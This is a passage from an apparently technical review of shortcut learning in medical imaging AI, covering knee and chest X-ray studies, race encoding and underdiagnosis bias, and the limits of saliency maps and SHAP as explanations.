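Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) showed how easily a model can appear to find something in a medical image that cannot be there. They trained simple networks to predict from knee X-rays which patients avoid refried beans and which avoid beer. The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study of joint disease. There were more than 25,000 of them, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*. The networks achieved an AUC of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer.

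The models relied on several facts other than diet that the images reveal. The researchers don't think knees contain a record of diet or that the result was due to chance. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, an announcement from the researchers' own institution, lists differences in X-ray equipment and markers of the clinical site. If patients at one clinic drink less beer, and that clinic has its own make of machine, a model can predict beer drinking by recognising the machine.

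Some of the signal may even be anatomical. Men's knees are larger than women's on average, so if the men in the study drank more beer, a model could use bone size to predict who abstains. Bone size is a real feature of the body, so the model might also work at another hospital with different machines, but that would not show that beer changes the knee.

Hill's team tried to remove the unwanted signals, with only marginal success. Hill told Dartmouth Health that when they prevented a model from using one signal, it learned another that it had previously ignored. It could also learn the year an X-ray was taken. The team concluded that processing the images beforehand is not a simple way to remove or adjust such signals. We would expect this if the information is spread over many overlapping cues, as in the example of the 700 places.

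The beer result makes it hard to judge a signal by its AUC. Poplin's team reported an AUC of 0.70 for predicting major heart events from retinal photographs, slightly lower than the 0.73 for beer. AUCs from different tasks aren't strictly comparable, but nobody could tell from these two numbers which model had found something medical. The heart result is more believable because doctors already know that high blood pressure and diabetes damage the vessels of the retina, and a higher AUC would not replace that medical knowledge.

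### Diagnosis with the lungs hidden

If a model can diagnose a lung disease from an X-ray with the lungs blacked out, it must be using something outside them. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) tried this on 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection. They trained models to detect five conditions, including pneumonia, pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart).

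The researchers made five versions of the images and trained separate models on each. The first version was the whole film. The second had the lungs blacked out along their outline, and the third had a rectangle around the lungs blacked out, which also hides their shape. The fourth showed only the lungs, and the fifth showed only the rectangle.

When the training and test images had the same masking, the AUC for effusion was between 0.85 and 0.93. For pneumonia, models trained and tested with the rectangle containing the lungs masked still scored 0.74. Simple models given only the patient's birth year, the patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam scored 0.72 for effusion and 0.60 for pneumonia. The image models therefore seem to have used more than those three facts.

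Models trained on whole chest X-rays did better when the lungs were hidden than when only the lungs were visible. They may still have used real signs of disease, because effusions collect at the edge of the lungs, where a tight outline may cut them off, and the heart lies outside the lungs. Scores rose considerably when the researchers showed the whole rectangle around the lungs, so some of what the models used was close to the lungs and may have been legitimate. The black shapes used to hide parts of the images were also unlike anything in the training data, which may have affected the scores.

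Features outside the lungs can be clues to illness without being signs of the disease in question. Sourget and colleagues found that, in one case, a pacemaker raised a model's score for cardiomegaly, or an enlarged heart. People with enlarged hearts may be more likely to have pacemakers, but a pacemaker doesn't enlarge the heart. A reviewer could spot this case, but in other images the model used areas near the edge of the film for no reason the researchers could identify.

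The team also tested the models on whole films from another collection, ChestX-ray14. Models trained with the rectangle hidden scored only 0.52 to 0.58, which suggests that their signals were specific to the Spanish films. Some of the drop could have come from training these models on masked films and testing them on unmasked ones, but models trained on whole films still scored only 0.56 to 0.72.

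### What one radiology resident could see

Sourget and colleagues also asked a radiology resident with five years of experience to read 75 of the test images, three for each combination of condition and masking. The images with the lungs hidden contained 35 instances of the five conditions, and he found two. One was an enlarged heart, which is still visible when only the lungs are hidden.

This is weak evidence of a gap between models and people, though it is better than a general belief that radiologists can't do the task. The only reader had no information about the patient or the direction of the beam, and he remarked that one diagnosis would depend heavily on the beam's direction. The researchers chose the images by the model's scores, taking one high, one middling and one low for each combination, and some were of poor quality. The reader also found the task hard on whole films.

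He also practised on only ten images, whereas the models had trained on tens of thousands of labelled films. The researchers counted how many conditions he found but graded the models by AUC, so the two results are on different scales. The test shows that an experienced reader did not recognise most of these conditions without the lungs, but not that he couldn't have learned to.

### The right place but the wrong feature

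A similar test used models that detect glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve, from retinal photographs. Doctors look for signs of it in the optic disc. With the disc hidden, the models' AUC was 0.58 or 0.44, depending on the mask, which is close to guessing. With only the disc visible, it was 0.78. These results at first suggested that the models relied on the same region that doctors examine.

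Sourget and colleagues then varied the size of the masks. Doctors compare the size of the disc with that of the cup, a hollow at its centre, because the size of the disc alone doesn't indicate glaucoma. But when the researchers enlarged the visible area for only one group of patients, the model trained on discs used the difference in size to separate the groups perfectly, with an AUC of 1.0 at the smallest enlargement they tried.

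The enlargement was artificial, so the test doesn't establish how much the model relied on disc size in ordinary photographs. It does show that knowing which part of an image a model uses is not enough. Disc size also varies between populations, so a model that used it could do worse for groups that were rare in its training data. Doctors may make the same mistake, since they tend to miss glaucoma in small discs and suspect it in large ones.

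### Does the race signal come from the patient or the picture?

Researchers disagree about how much of the race signal comes from the way technicians take X-rays. Gichoya and colleagues concluded that their models did not rely on local differences in how hospitals image patients of different races. The models worked at other hospitals, and they still worked when trained on films from a single machine or hospital site. The researchers add that in two of the three collections, all patients were imaged in the same places by the same processes, "presumably independently of race".

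That presumption may be wrong. A technician can X-ray a standing patient from behind, or X-ray a patient from the front, often with a portable machine at the bedside. If patients of one race are more often too ill to stand, or more often arrive through the emergency department, the view will be a clue to race. The clue would also work at any other hospital with the same pattern, so tests on data from those hospitals would not expose it.

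Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, challenged Gichoya's conclusion. According to Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, technical factors such as the X-ray view were major contributors to a model's ability to detect race. Lotter also reports that mitigating these factors reduced underdiagnosis bias, where a model misses disease more often in some groups than in others. If so, part of the gap between groups came from how the X-rays were taken, and developers can address that without first explaining the whole race signal.

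Both findings may be right. Gichoya's tests show that a model can recognise race when all the images come from one machine. They don't show that a model ignores differences between machines when they are there, and the view can still vary between images from one machine. With so many overlapping cues, a model might use the view when it helps and do nearly as well without it.

The view alone can't explain an AUC of 0.97. If 60% of Black patients and 40% of White patients had bedside films, a model using only the view would have an AUC of 0.60. An AUC of 0.97 would require a difference of 94 percentage points. Either many technical factors would have to combine to produce that AUC, or much of the signal would have to come from the patients' bodies.

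Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, asked whether a model could detect race from a count of how many pixels have each shade of grey, without knowing where any of them are. Sutariya and Petersen report that it could. Gichoya's team had found that average brightness gave an AUC of only 0.50, but a full count keeps much more information than an average. The mix of shades depends on how much bone, fat and muscle the patient has, but also on the exposure and the software that adjusts the contrast, so Burns's result could reflect either the patient's anatomy or how the image was made.

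Sutariya and Petersen trained a model to diagnose disease from frontal films only, then measured how well race could be predicted from its internal numbers. Cropping the films to the lungs lowered the AUC for race from 0.62 to 0.59 on outside films and left it unchanged at 0.64 on films from the original hospital. Blacking out everything except the lungs lowered it to 0.57 on outside films, but the AUC for diagnosis there also fell, from 0.74 to 0.70. Some of the information lies outside the lungs, but the results don't show whether it comes from the shoulders and soft tissue or from the edges of the picture. These figures are not comparable with Gichoya's 0.97, which came from networks trained to detect race from the start.

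A more direct experiment would be to X-ray the same patients in both positions and on two machines, and check whether a model's race score changed. Any change would have to come from how the X-ray was taken, because the patient was the same.

Even if the signal turned out to be entirely anatomical, it could still be a shortcut, because a real difference in average build between groups is not a sign of pneumonia. The remedy would depend on the signal's source. A hospital can standardise its imaging settings or adjust for the view, but those steps would not remove differences in patients' anatomy.

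### What a reviewer would need

To judge whether a signal is a real marker, a reviewer would first need records of the machine, site, view, settings and date for every image. She could then compare patients whose images were taken in the same way. A real marker should still separate the sick from the healthy among images from one machine in one view. If the signal fails to do so, it probably reflects the equipment or the kind of patient who gets that view.

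She would also want cases in which only the disease or only the equipment changes. If a patient has two X-rays on different machines on the same day, the score should stay about the same. If pneumonia clears up between two X-rays from one machine, the score should fall. Developers can also investigate this by changing the training data. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, for example, strengthens or weakens a suspected link in the data to see how the model responds.

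Results from other hospitals help tell a real signal from an artefact only if the suspected shortcut is absent there. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* warns that the shortcut may also be present at other hospitals.

The bean experiment suggests another easy check. Before believing that a model has found a new sign of disease, researchers could train the same kind of network on the same images to predict something the images can't plausibly show. If that network predicts beer drinking with an AUC of 0.73, an AUC of 0.70 for the disease is weak evidence that the model has found a medical sign.

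A biological explanation would strengthen the case, but a signal can be real without one, and doctors have often used signs before they understood them. The harder problem is that a reviewer can control only for factors that someone has thought to record. Hill's team knew about the machines and the sites, and their models could still predict the year.

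## Does a diagnostic model act on an attribute it can detect?

A diagnostic model can contain information about a patient's race without using it, and researchers disagree about how much chest X-ray models do use it. The evidence is much stronger that these models miss disease more often in some groups than in others. But the use of race is only one possible cause of this gap, and a reviewer who checks one case at a time probably won't notice the gap or its cause.

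### Prediction, encoding and use

Gichoya and colleagues showed that a model trained to recognise race from X-rays can predict it. A model trained only to find disease encodes race if its internal numbers carry information about it, and uses that information if its diagnoses would change without it.

In the race study, Gichoya and colleagues move rather quickly from showing that models can predict race to suggesting that models use it. The study found no new gaps between races, yet they write that models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different health outcomes for different racial groups. They infer this from the gaps in earlier studies and the models' ability to recognise race, but both could be real without one causing the other. A doctor, for example, can often guess a patient's age from her voice and still read her X-ray without considering her age.

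Showing that a diagnostic model encodes race comes closer to showing that it uses race, but doesn't prove it either. DenseNet-121, a network common in this research, reduces each X-ray to 1,024 numbers, and its last layer computes a disease score as a weighted sum of them. To test for encoding, researchers keep the rest of the network fixed and train a new last layer, called a probe, to predict race from the same numbers. The probe has its own weights, so it may combine the numbers in a way that the original last layer does not.

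An invented model with only two internal numbers, *h₁* and *h₂*, shows the difference:

disease score = *h₁ + h₂*

group score = *h₁ − h₂*

Suppose a model represents each patient with two numbers and adds them to get a disease score. A probe subtracts the second number from the first to get a group score. Patients with the numbers (3, 1) and (1, 3) both have a disease score of 4. Their group scores are 2 and −2, so the probe can tell them apart, although the difference has no effect on the diagnosis. Now suppose the first patient's group had more recorded illness in the training data, and training produced weights of 1.2 and 0.8 for the disease score. The two patients would then score 4.4 and 3.6. The diagnosis now depends on the group, but the probe gives the same result as before.

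### Who gets a false all-clear

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, measured how often models gave ill patients the label "no finding", which means that the model detected no disease. They call this error underdiagnosis. They trained DenseNet-121 on three public collections with 707,626 X-rays in all. If a hospital used such a model to decide whom doctors should see first, an underdiagnosed patient would wait longer.

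Only the Boston collection, MIMIC-CXR, recorded race and insurance. There, underdiagnosis was more common in Black and Hispanic patients, women, patients under 20, and patients with Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes. In the National Institutes of Health collection, however, underdiagnosis was most common in men and patients over 80, although the test set had only 37 "no finding" films from patients over 80.

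Groups with more false all-clears generally had fewer false alarms. A model that was just less accurate on a group's films would make more mistakes of both kinds, so these models seem more likely to label patients in some groups healthy. A model would produce this pattern if it lowered its scores for Black patients. It would also do so if it had learned that young people are usually healthy and the Black patients in the collection were younger.

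The labels are another possible cause. Software extracted them from doctors' reports, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues point out that doctors underdiagnose some of the same groups. If a doctor missed a Black patient's disease, the label would be "no finding", and a model that repeated the mistake would be scored as correct. The true gap could therefore be larger than the measured one.

*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, by Ben Glocker and three colleagues at Imperial College London, tested how much of the gap came from differences between the patient groups. In Stanford's CheXpert dataset, Black patients were on average 5 to 8 years younger than White and Asian patients. The researchers resampled the test sets so that the racial groups were equal in size and similar in age and disease rates, then retested the same models.

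| | Original test set: Black / White | Redrawn test set: Black / White |
|---|---|---|
| False all-clears, Stanford | 23% / 20% | 20% / 20% |
| False all-clears, Boston | 25% / 19% | 21% / 20% |
| Effusions found, Stanford | 71% / 77% | 72% / 78% |
| Effusions found, Boston | 79% / 84% | 80% / 85% |

The gap in false all-clears almost disappeared, but the gap in finding effusions stayed the same. When Glocker's team trained a model on one collection and tested it on the other, the gaps stayed about the same, which suggests that they came more from the patients in the test set than from what the model learned in training.

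Matching the groups helps explain a gap in underdiagnosis but doesn't change its effect on patients. In the original Boston test set, an ill Black patient was more likely than an ill White patient to get a false all-clear, whether the reason was race or age. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that underdiagnosis rates should be equal even where groups differ in how common a disease is. The cause matters for choosing a remedy, because removing all information about race would achieve little if the model was responding to age.

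### Race in a network that never saw an X-ray

Gichoya and colleagues used a probe to show that disease models encode race. Glocker's team later ran the same kind of probe on networks that could not have learned about race from X-rays.

On the Stanford films, a probe on an ordinary disease model predicted race with an AUC of 0.78 to 0.80, depending on the racial group. The range was 0.77 to 0.79 when the disease model had trained only on White patients, and the same for a network trained only on everyday photographs. A probe on a network with random weights still reached 0.67 to 0.75.

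A successful probe therefore shows that information about race was in the film and survived the network's processing. It doesn't show that the network learned to extract race while being trained to detect disease, or that it uses race in its diagnosis. A failed probe would be more informative, because a diagnosis can't depend on information that the network has lost.

The team also trained a network to predict disease, race and sex at the same time. It detected disease about as well as the ordinary model, so training it to predict race brought no obvious benefit. Its AUC for race was about 0.17 higher than the probe's, which means the ordinary disease model had kept much less information about race than it could have.

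Finally, Glocker's team plotted the networks' internal numbers to see whether patients who differed in race also differed along the direction that separated ill from healthy. They saw no obvious pattern, but effusion scores for Black patients differed from those of other patients in statistical tests. They concluded that there was no strong evidence that the models used race, and warned that their plots could miss weak links. Their results make heavy reliance on race unlikely in these models but don't rule out some reliance.

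### Stronger encoding, larger gaps

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) concluded that medical imaging models do use demographic shortcuts. The team trained 3,456 models on the Boston films, varying the disease, the attribute, the training method and the settings. For each model, they measured how well a probe could predict the attribute and how much the rate of missed disease differed between groups.

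Models that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.71 for race and effusion, so differences in encoding were associated with about half of the variation in the gap. It was 0.82 for age and "no finding" and 0.59 for sex and pneumothorax. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a model may encode an attribute without using it, but they interpret the consistent correlations as a sign that the models do use these attributes.

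A correlation across models is weaker evidence, because the models were trained differently and a setting that made a model keep more information about race could have widened the gap in some other way. The researchers found stronger evidence when they tried to remove the shortcuts. With ordinary training, the miss rate for an enlarged heart differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Training methods that removed information about the group, or that gave more weight to the group with the worst results, closed the gap with little loss in AUC.

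This comes closer to showing that the model uses the attribute, since the researchers changed how it encoded age and the gap changed too. But the training methods altered the whole model, and one method that worked isn't designed to remove information about the group. Age also has a real link to heart disease, so the result may not carry over to race.

The improvement often failed to carry over to other hospitals. Yang and colleagues compared each model's gap on the Boston films with its gap on films from elsewhere, for 16 combinations of disease and attribute. In five, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more, fairness in Boston was only weakly positively correlated with fairness elsewhere. Overall accuracy carried over much better. Models that encoded less about the patient's demographics were often the fairest at new hospitals, so encoding may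 be a warning sign even if it doesn't prove that the model uses the information. A reviewer at a new hospital can't assume that a developer's fairness results apply to her patients.

### Taking race out

In a newer study, *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to measure directly how much models use a patient attribute. They took six large pretrained image networks and 230,697 films from the Boston hospital. They used a linear formula to predict each of a network's internal numbers from the patient's race, and subtracted the prediction. Then they retrained the last layer to detect disease and measured how far its AUC dropped. They repeated this for 24 attributes and ten X-ray findings.

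| Attribute | AUC for detecting the attribute | Average drop in AUC for findings after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The networks encoded sex most strongly, but removing it barely affected their performance. Removing heart failure, which was harder to detect, lowered performance far more. The best predictor of the drop was how strongly an attribute was associated with a finding among the hospital's patients, which explained about half of the variation. Removing race barely changed the racial gap in AUC, which went from 0.071 to 0.070.

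This is the best evidence so far that a model can encode race without depending on it much, but it has several weaknesses. The subtraction removed only what a linear formula could capture, and a more flexible probe could still predict race with an AUC of 0.91. The researchers also retrained the last layer after each removal, which could have let other signals replace the lost information. A small drop in performance therefore shows that a retrained model can perform nearly as well without the removed information, but it doesn't show how much the original model relied on it. All six networks were otherwise frozen, whereas developers usually adjust the whole network for a product.

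A model can also miss many more ill patients in one group while its overall AUC barely falls. Suppose that ill patients score two standard deviations higher than healthy ones on average, that scores follow a bell curve, and that a fifth of patients belong to group B. With a cut-off halfway between the two averages, the model misses 16% of ill patients. If every score in group B is then lowered by 0.3 standard deviations, the AUC over all patients falls only from 0.9214 to 0.9199, but the model misses 24% of ill patients in group B. So Kim and colleagues may be right that race hardly affects how well these models rank patients overall, while it still affects who falls below a cut-off.

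The figures for the racial gap should also be read with caution. Each is the difference between the highest and lowest AUC among four racial groups, for one model and one finding. When some groups are small, chance alone makes this difference greater than zero. Averaged over models and findings, the four groups' AUCs were close together, between 0.752 and 0.767.

### The same films read by radiologists

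*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared a model called CheXzero with radiologists. CheXzero learned by matching X-rays to the written reports that came with them, without disease labels. To diagnose an X-ray, it calculates whether the image fits better with a sentence such as "The patient has pneumonia" or with its opposite.

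On 666 films from Stanford, CheXzero was about as accurate as three radiologists or better, with an AUC of 0.938 for effusion. But its miss rates differed more by sex, age and race than the radiologists' did. The comparison for race is uncertain because Black patients account for about 5% of the whole Stanford collection. If the test set has a similar share, it holds about 36 films from Black patients, and only some of those show any given disease. One missed case could then change the miss rate for Black patients by several percentage points.

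Unlike the race study, this study also tested whether radiologists could detect these attributes. Three radiologists, each with more than ten years of experience in chest imaging, guessed the sex, age and race of patients from 480 Boston films. They did fairly well on sex, much worse on age, and only slightly better than chance on race. A probe on CheXzero identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.78, but it had trained on labelled examples, while the radiologists had no practice beforehand.

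The model encoded race, which the radiologists could hardly detect, and it had larger gaps than they did. Yang and colleagues say that the encoding "might drive" the gaps, but the model and the radiologists differ in many other ways that could also explain them. The correct answers for the Stanford films also came from radiologists, who may share habits with the three readers. When Kim and colleagues used their linear method to remove race from CheXzero's internal numbers, its AUC dropped by only 0.0013.

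The researchers also added the patient's sex, age or race to the sentences, as in "The female patient has pneumonia". This reduced the gaps for some findings but not for pneumonia. Naming a group in the sentence can therefore change the model's output, but this test doesn't measure how the model responds to a group it could infer from the film.

### What a reviewer can and can't fix

A reviewer who doesn't know which group each patient is in can reduce a gap between groups, whatever its cause, without finding out that it exists. Suppose a model screens 1,000 patients, 800 in group A and 200 in group B, and 20% of each group are ill. The model finds 90% of the ill patients in group A and 60% in group B. A reviewer then reads every film and catches half of the cases the model missed.

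| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 800 | 200 |
| Ill patients | 160 | 40 |
| Found by the model | 144 (90%) | 24 (60%) |
| Missed by the model | 16 | 16 |
| Caught by the reviewer | 8 | 8 |
| Found in the end | 152 (95%) | 32 (80%) |

The model alone finds 84% of ill patients, and the reviewer's help raises this to 92%. Her help also narrows the gap between the groups from 30 percentage points to 15, but an ill patient in group B is still four times as likely to go undiagnosed as one in group A (20% against 5%).

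She sees 16 missed cases, and nothing about them suggests a problem with group B. Even if someone told her each patient's group, she would count eight from each and might conclude that the model treats the groups equally. To see the gap, she would also need to know that group A has four times as many ill patients. To bring group B up to 95%, she would have to catch 14 of its 16 missed cases, compared with 8 of 16 in group A. She has no reason to check group B's patients more closely when she doesn't know which patients they are.

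The table would look the same if the model lowered its scores for group B, if the disease looked different in that group, or if technicians X-rayed the group's patients at the bedside more often. Each cause needs a different fix, and the missed cases alone aren't enough to identify the cause.

### What would show dependence in a product

Suppose a hospital suspects that its pneumonia software uses race. It could start by comparing the software's miss rates across racial groups, at the cut-off used in practice, among patients of similar age and severity whose X-rays were taken in the same way. The diagnoses should come from something other than the original X-ray reports, such as CT scans, so that doctors' mistakes in those reports don't affect the comparison. Any remaining gap would be a reason to suspect that the software uses race, but the groups could still differ in something that nobody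 recorded.

To show that a diagnosis depends on information about race, someone has to change that information, hold the rest as steady as possible, and see whether the diagnosis changes. Nobody can do this cleanly to the film, because the signal is spread across the whole image, but a developer could do it inside the model by removing information about race from the internal numbers and leaving the last layer unchanged from the product. If the scores in one group then changed enough to move patients across the cut-off, the product was using that information or something closely tied to it. The developer would also have to confirm that even a flexible probe could no longer detect race, and that removing an equal amount of unrelated information did not have the same effect. Kim and colleagues included a control of this kind in one of their checks.

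Developers can also apply the method in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* to race, and check whether the gap grows as a model encodes race more strongly. This is more convincing than comparing models that happen to encode race to different degrees, because the developer controls the encoding. But it shows how a type of model behaves, and may not show whether the version on sale acts on race.

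Software designed to detect shortcuts automatically is a poor substitute. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026, preprint) compared 13 detection methods, three of which reported a shortcut every time on artificial data that contained none. Only two of the other ten flagged race in models applied to the Boston films. The toolkit also defines a shortcut as information about a group that remains in a model's internal numbers after accounting for the disease label. The invented model with two numbers would meet that definition even with equal weights, when the group has no effect on the diagnosis.

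A hospital that receives only a score for each film can measure the gap, but it depends on the developer for the removal test, which requires access to the model's internal numbers.

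## Can explanation methods show a reviewer what the model used?

Explanation methods can sometimes show a reviewer what the model used, but mostly when the reviewer already suspects it. They can help confirm that a model relies on a visible shortcut, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray. In tests, they did badly with shortcuts the user hadn't been told about, and had the most trouble with one that is hard to see. This is partly because most of these methods point to a place in the image, and one place can contain several signals.

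### From a gradient to a heat map

The simplest saliency map answers a narrow question about each pixel: if this pixel became slightly brighter, how much would the score change? Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, write the answer as a gradient:

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

Here *x* is the list of pixel values, *S* is the predictor's score for one diagnosis, and *E(x)* has one number for each pixel. Software colours each pixel by the size of its number and lays the colours over the film.

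Suppose a predictor reads only two numbers from an X-ray, the brightness of a patch of lung and the brightness of the corner where technicians place a metal token:

score = 3 · lung + 1 · corner

The gradient is (3, 1), so the lung is three times as bright as the corner on the map. Because this predictor is a weighted sum, every patient gets the same map. In a deep network, the gradient differs from film to film and describes only how small changes to each film would affect the output.

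Grad-CAM, a popular variant in medical imaging, works with larger areas. A deep layer of an image network produces a stack of coarse grids, each with high values where the network has detected some pattern. Grad-CAM weights each grid by how strongly the score responds to it, adds up the weighted grids and keeps only the positive values. The result shows where the important patterns were but not which patterns they were, so hazy tissue and grain from the detector can produce the same hot spot.

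### How SHAP divides up a score

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, divides the difference between a patient's score and the average score among the input features. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together.

The calculation begins with every feature hidden, so the best guess at the score is the average over all patients. It then reveals the features one at a time and records how far the expected score moves at each step. The result can depend on the order, so SHAP averages over every possible order:

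φᵢ = Σ [ |T|! · (|F| − |T| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ v(T with i) − v(T) ]

*F* is the set of all features, and the sum runs over every set *T* that leaves out feature *i*. *v(T)* is the expected score when only the features in *T* are known. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in *T* come before *i*.

A small case makes this easier to follow. Imagine a predictor that gives these scores for pneumonia:

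| | Token on the film | No token |
|---|---|---|
| Haze in the lung | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| No haze | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Half of all films show haze and half have a token, independently of each other, so the average score is 0.45. A new film has both and scores 0.9. Considering the haze first raises the expected score from 0.45 to 0.7, while considering it after the token raises the score from 0.6 to 0.9. The haze's SHAP value is the average of these two increases, 0.275. The token's value, calculated the same way, is 0.175. The two values add up to 0.45, the difference between the film's score and the average.

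SHAP and a gradient map can highlight different parts of the same film. For a weighted sum of independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between this patient's value and the average. In the earlier predictor, which adds 3 · lung to 1 · corner, if the lung patch has exactly average brightness and the corner measures 1.0 against an average of 0.2, the SHAP values are 0 for the lung and 0.8 for the corner. The gradient map still highlights the lung, because the lung has the larger weight. Both results are correct, but SHAP measures how much each feature moved this prediction from the average, while the gradient measures how much the prediction would change if the feature changed. A reviewer looking at a heat map may not know which of these it shows.

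The full SHAP calculation is infeasible for an image, because even a film divided into 100 patches has more than 10³⁰ possible sets of patches. Software therefore samples some of them. Sourget and colleagues used SHAP on their chest X-ray models with a limit of 1,000 evaluations, and hid patches by blacking them out. They chose SHAP over gradient methods because earlier work had found that it did better on medical images with shortcuts. Blacking out patches creates a problem, because the resulting film is unlike anything in the model's training data.

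### The right place and the wrong property

A heat map over the right lung is less reassuring than it seems, because it doesn't show which feature of that region the model used. The lung region of an X-ray contains haze, fine grain from the detector and an overall brightness that depends on the exposure, and the map marks all three in the same colour.

Take a patch of lung with only two pixels, whose brightness values are *a* and *b*, and two predictors that read it:

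brightness predictor = a + b

grain predictor = 2 · (a − b)

The first model responds to a bright patch, which haze might produce. The second model responds to the contrast between neighbouring pixels, which could come from the scanner. On a film with *a* = 3 and *b* = 1, both models give a score of 4. If SHAP treats the patch as one feature and hides it by painting it black, both scores fall to 0, so SHAP gives the patch a value of 4 for both models.

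The gradient is (1, 1) for the brightness predictor and (2, −2) for the grain predictor. Many saliency maps ignore the signs and rescale the values so that the largest is 1, so the maps for both predictors highlight the two pixels equally. A map that kept the signs would distinguish the predictors in this case. But on a real film, the reviewer would have to spot the alternating signs among many thousands of pixels and know that they indicate texture.

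Maps for the glaucoma models in the study by Sourget and colleagues were ambiguous in the same way, since a map over the optic disc cannot show whether a model used the disc's size or the hollow at its centre. A signal spread over the whole image is even harder to identify from a map. If a predictor gives equal weight to 700 weak cues, as in the earlier example, its gradient map highlights all 700 places equally. The radiologists who looked for a pattern in the race models' heat maps found none.

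Developers nevertheless often treat the location a map highlights as reassurance. For *PulmoX-Net*, a model that sorts chest X-rays into nine categories, clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps of films that the model had classified correctly. In 93% of them the model's focus was wholly or partly on the lungs or chest, and the mean score for clinical plausibility was 4.39 out of 5. The chest fills most of a chest X-ray, so the first criterion is easy to meet. The plausibility score measures how right the maps looked to clinicians, and a map of the grain predictor would have looked right too. The clinicians also noticed artefacts drawing the model's attention in 9% of the maps, presumably artefacts they could see. The *PulmoX-Net* paper itself cautions that Grad-CAM gives only a coarse location.

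### Does the map depend on the model?

An explanation of a model should change when the model does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues turned this into two tests.

One test of saliency maps replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compares the maps before and after. Randomising the weights destroys what the network has learned, so a map that stays the same cannot be showing what it learned. Another test shuffles the training labels and trains a network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. This network does no better than chance on new images. A method that produces similar maps for this network and one trained on the correct labels is not explaining the link between images and labels.

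Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test, but Guided Backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed. Guided Backpropagation is a version of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network. The maps from the two failing methods barely changed even when the whole network was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model.

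Some other methods gave mixed results, which are more worrying for a human reviewer. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies the total by the difference between the two images. After the researchers randomised several blocks of a network, the method's maps still showed the outline of a bird, although the pattern of positive and negative values bore no resemblance to the original. The outline remains because multiplying an image by random numbers leaves its shapes recognisable. A person checking such a map by eye would see the bird and might conclude that the network had used it.

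*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the choice of task influenced these results. When a picture contains one object on a plain background, almost any map will highlight the object. The paper instead used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these tasks Guided Backpropagation also passed: its maps highlighted the relevant object and differed from those of a random network. The test may therefore have been too harsh on that method. The paper still accepts the test's principle that a map that does not depend on the model cannot explain it.

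Researchers still use the test on new methods, and can conclude too much when a method passes. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised the weights of a new image model, found that the saliency maps changed greatly, and took this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The change shows only that the maps depend on the weights. The maps of the grain and brightness predictors also depend on their weights, yet they look alike.

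### Comparing the maps with radiologists' markings

Another way to grade a heat map is to check whether it covers the disease. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, asked two radiologists to outline ten kinds of finding on X-rays from Stanford. A separate group of radiologists outlined the same findings as a human benchmark. The researchers then compared the second group's outlines, and the maps from seven saliency methods, with the first two radiologists' outlines.

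They scored the overlap by dividing the area two outlines share by the total area they cover together. They also used a more lenient measure, the hit rate, which depends only on whether the hottest point of the map falls inside the radiologists' outline.

Grad-CAM did best of the seven methods, but on average its overlap was 26.6% worse than the benchmark radiologists' and its hit rate 29.4% worse. The gap was widest for lung lesions, where overlap was 76.2% worse, and was generally wider for findings that were small or had complex shapes. On two findings, including consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid), Grad-CAM matched the first radiologists' outlines better than the benchmark radiologists did. Localisation tended to be better when the model was more confident.

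The model detected support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUC of 0.969, yet the hottest point of the saliency map fell on the device only 36% of the time. The model may have used the device and the map failed to show it, or the map may have been right and the model used something else that tends to appear with devices. Saporta and colleagues say they could not easily tell whether the model or the saliency method was at fault. A reviewer who sees a heat map highlight an unexpected area has the same problem, and has no second group of radiologists to consult.

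The hit rate has become a standard measure for this kind of work. *MedicalPatchNet*, which presents a later model with its explanation built into its design, uses it on the same set of outlines. Because the hit rate measures agreement with doctors, it can favor a map that misrepresents what the model used. If a model diagnosed pneumonia from the token in the corner, a faithful map would highlight the token and score a miss, while a misleading map that highlighted the lung would score a hit. Radiologists can't outline an imperceptible signal, so a map of one has nothing to be compared with.

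### Looking for a shortcut that nobody has mentioned

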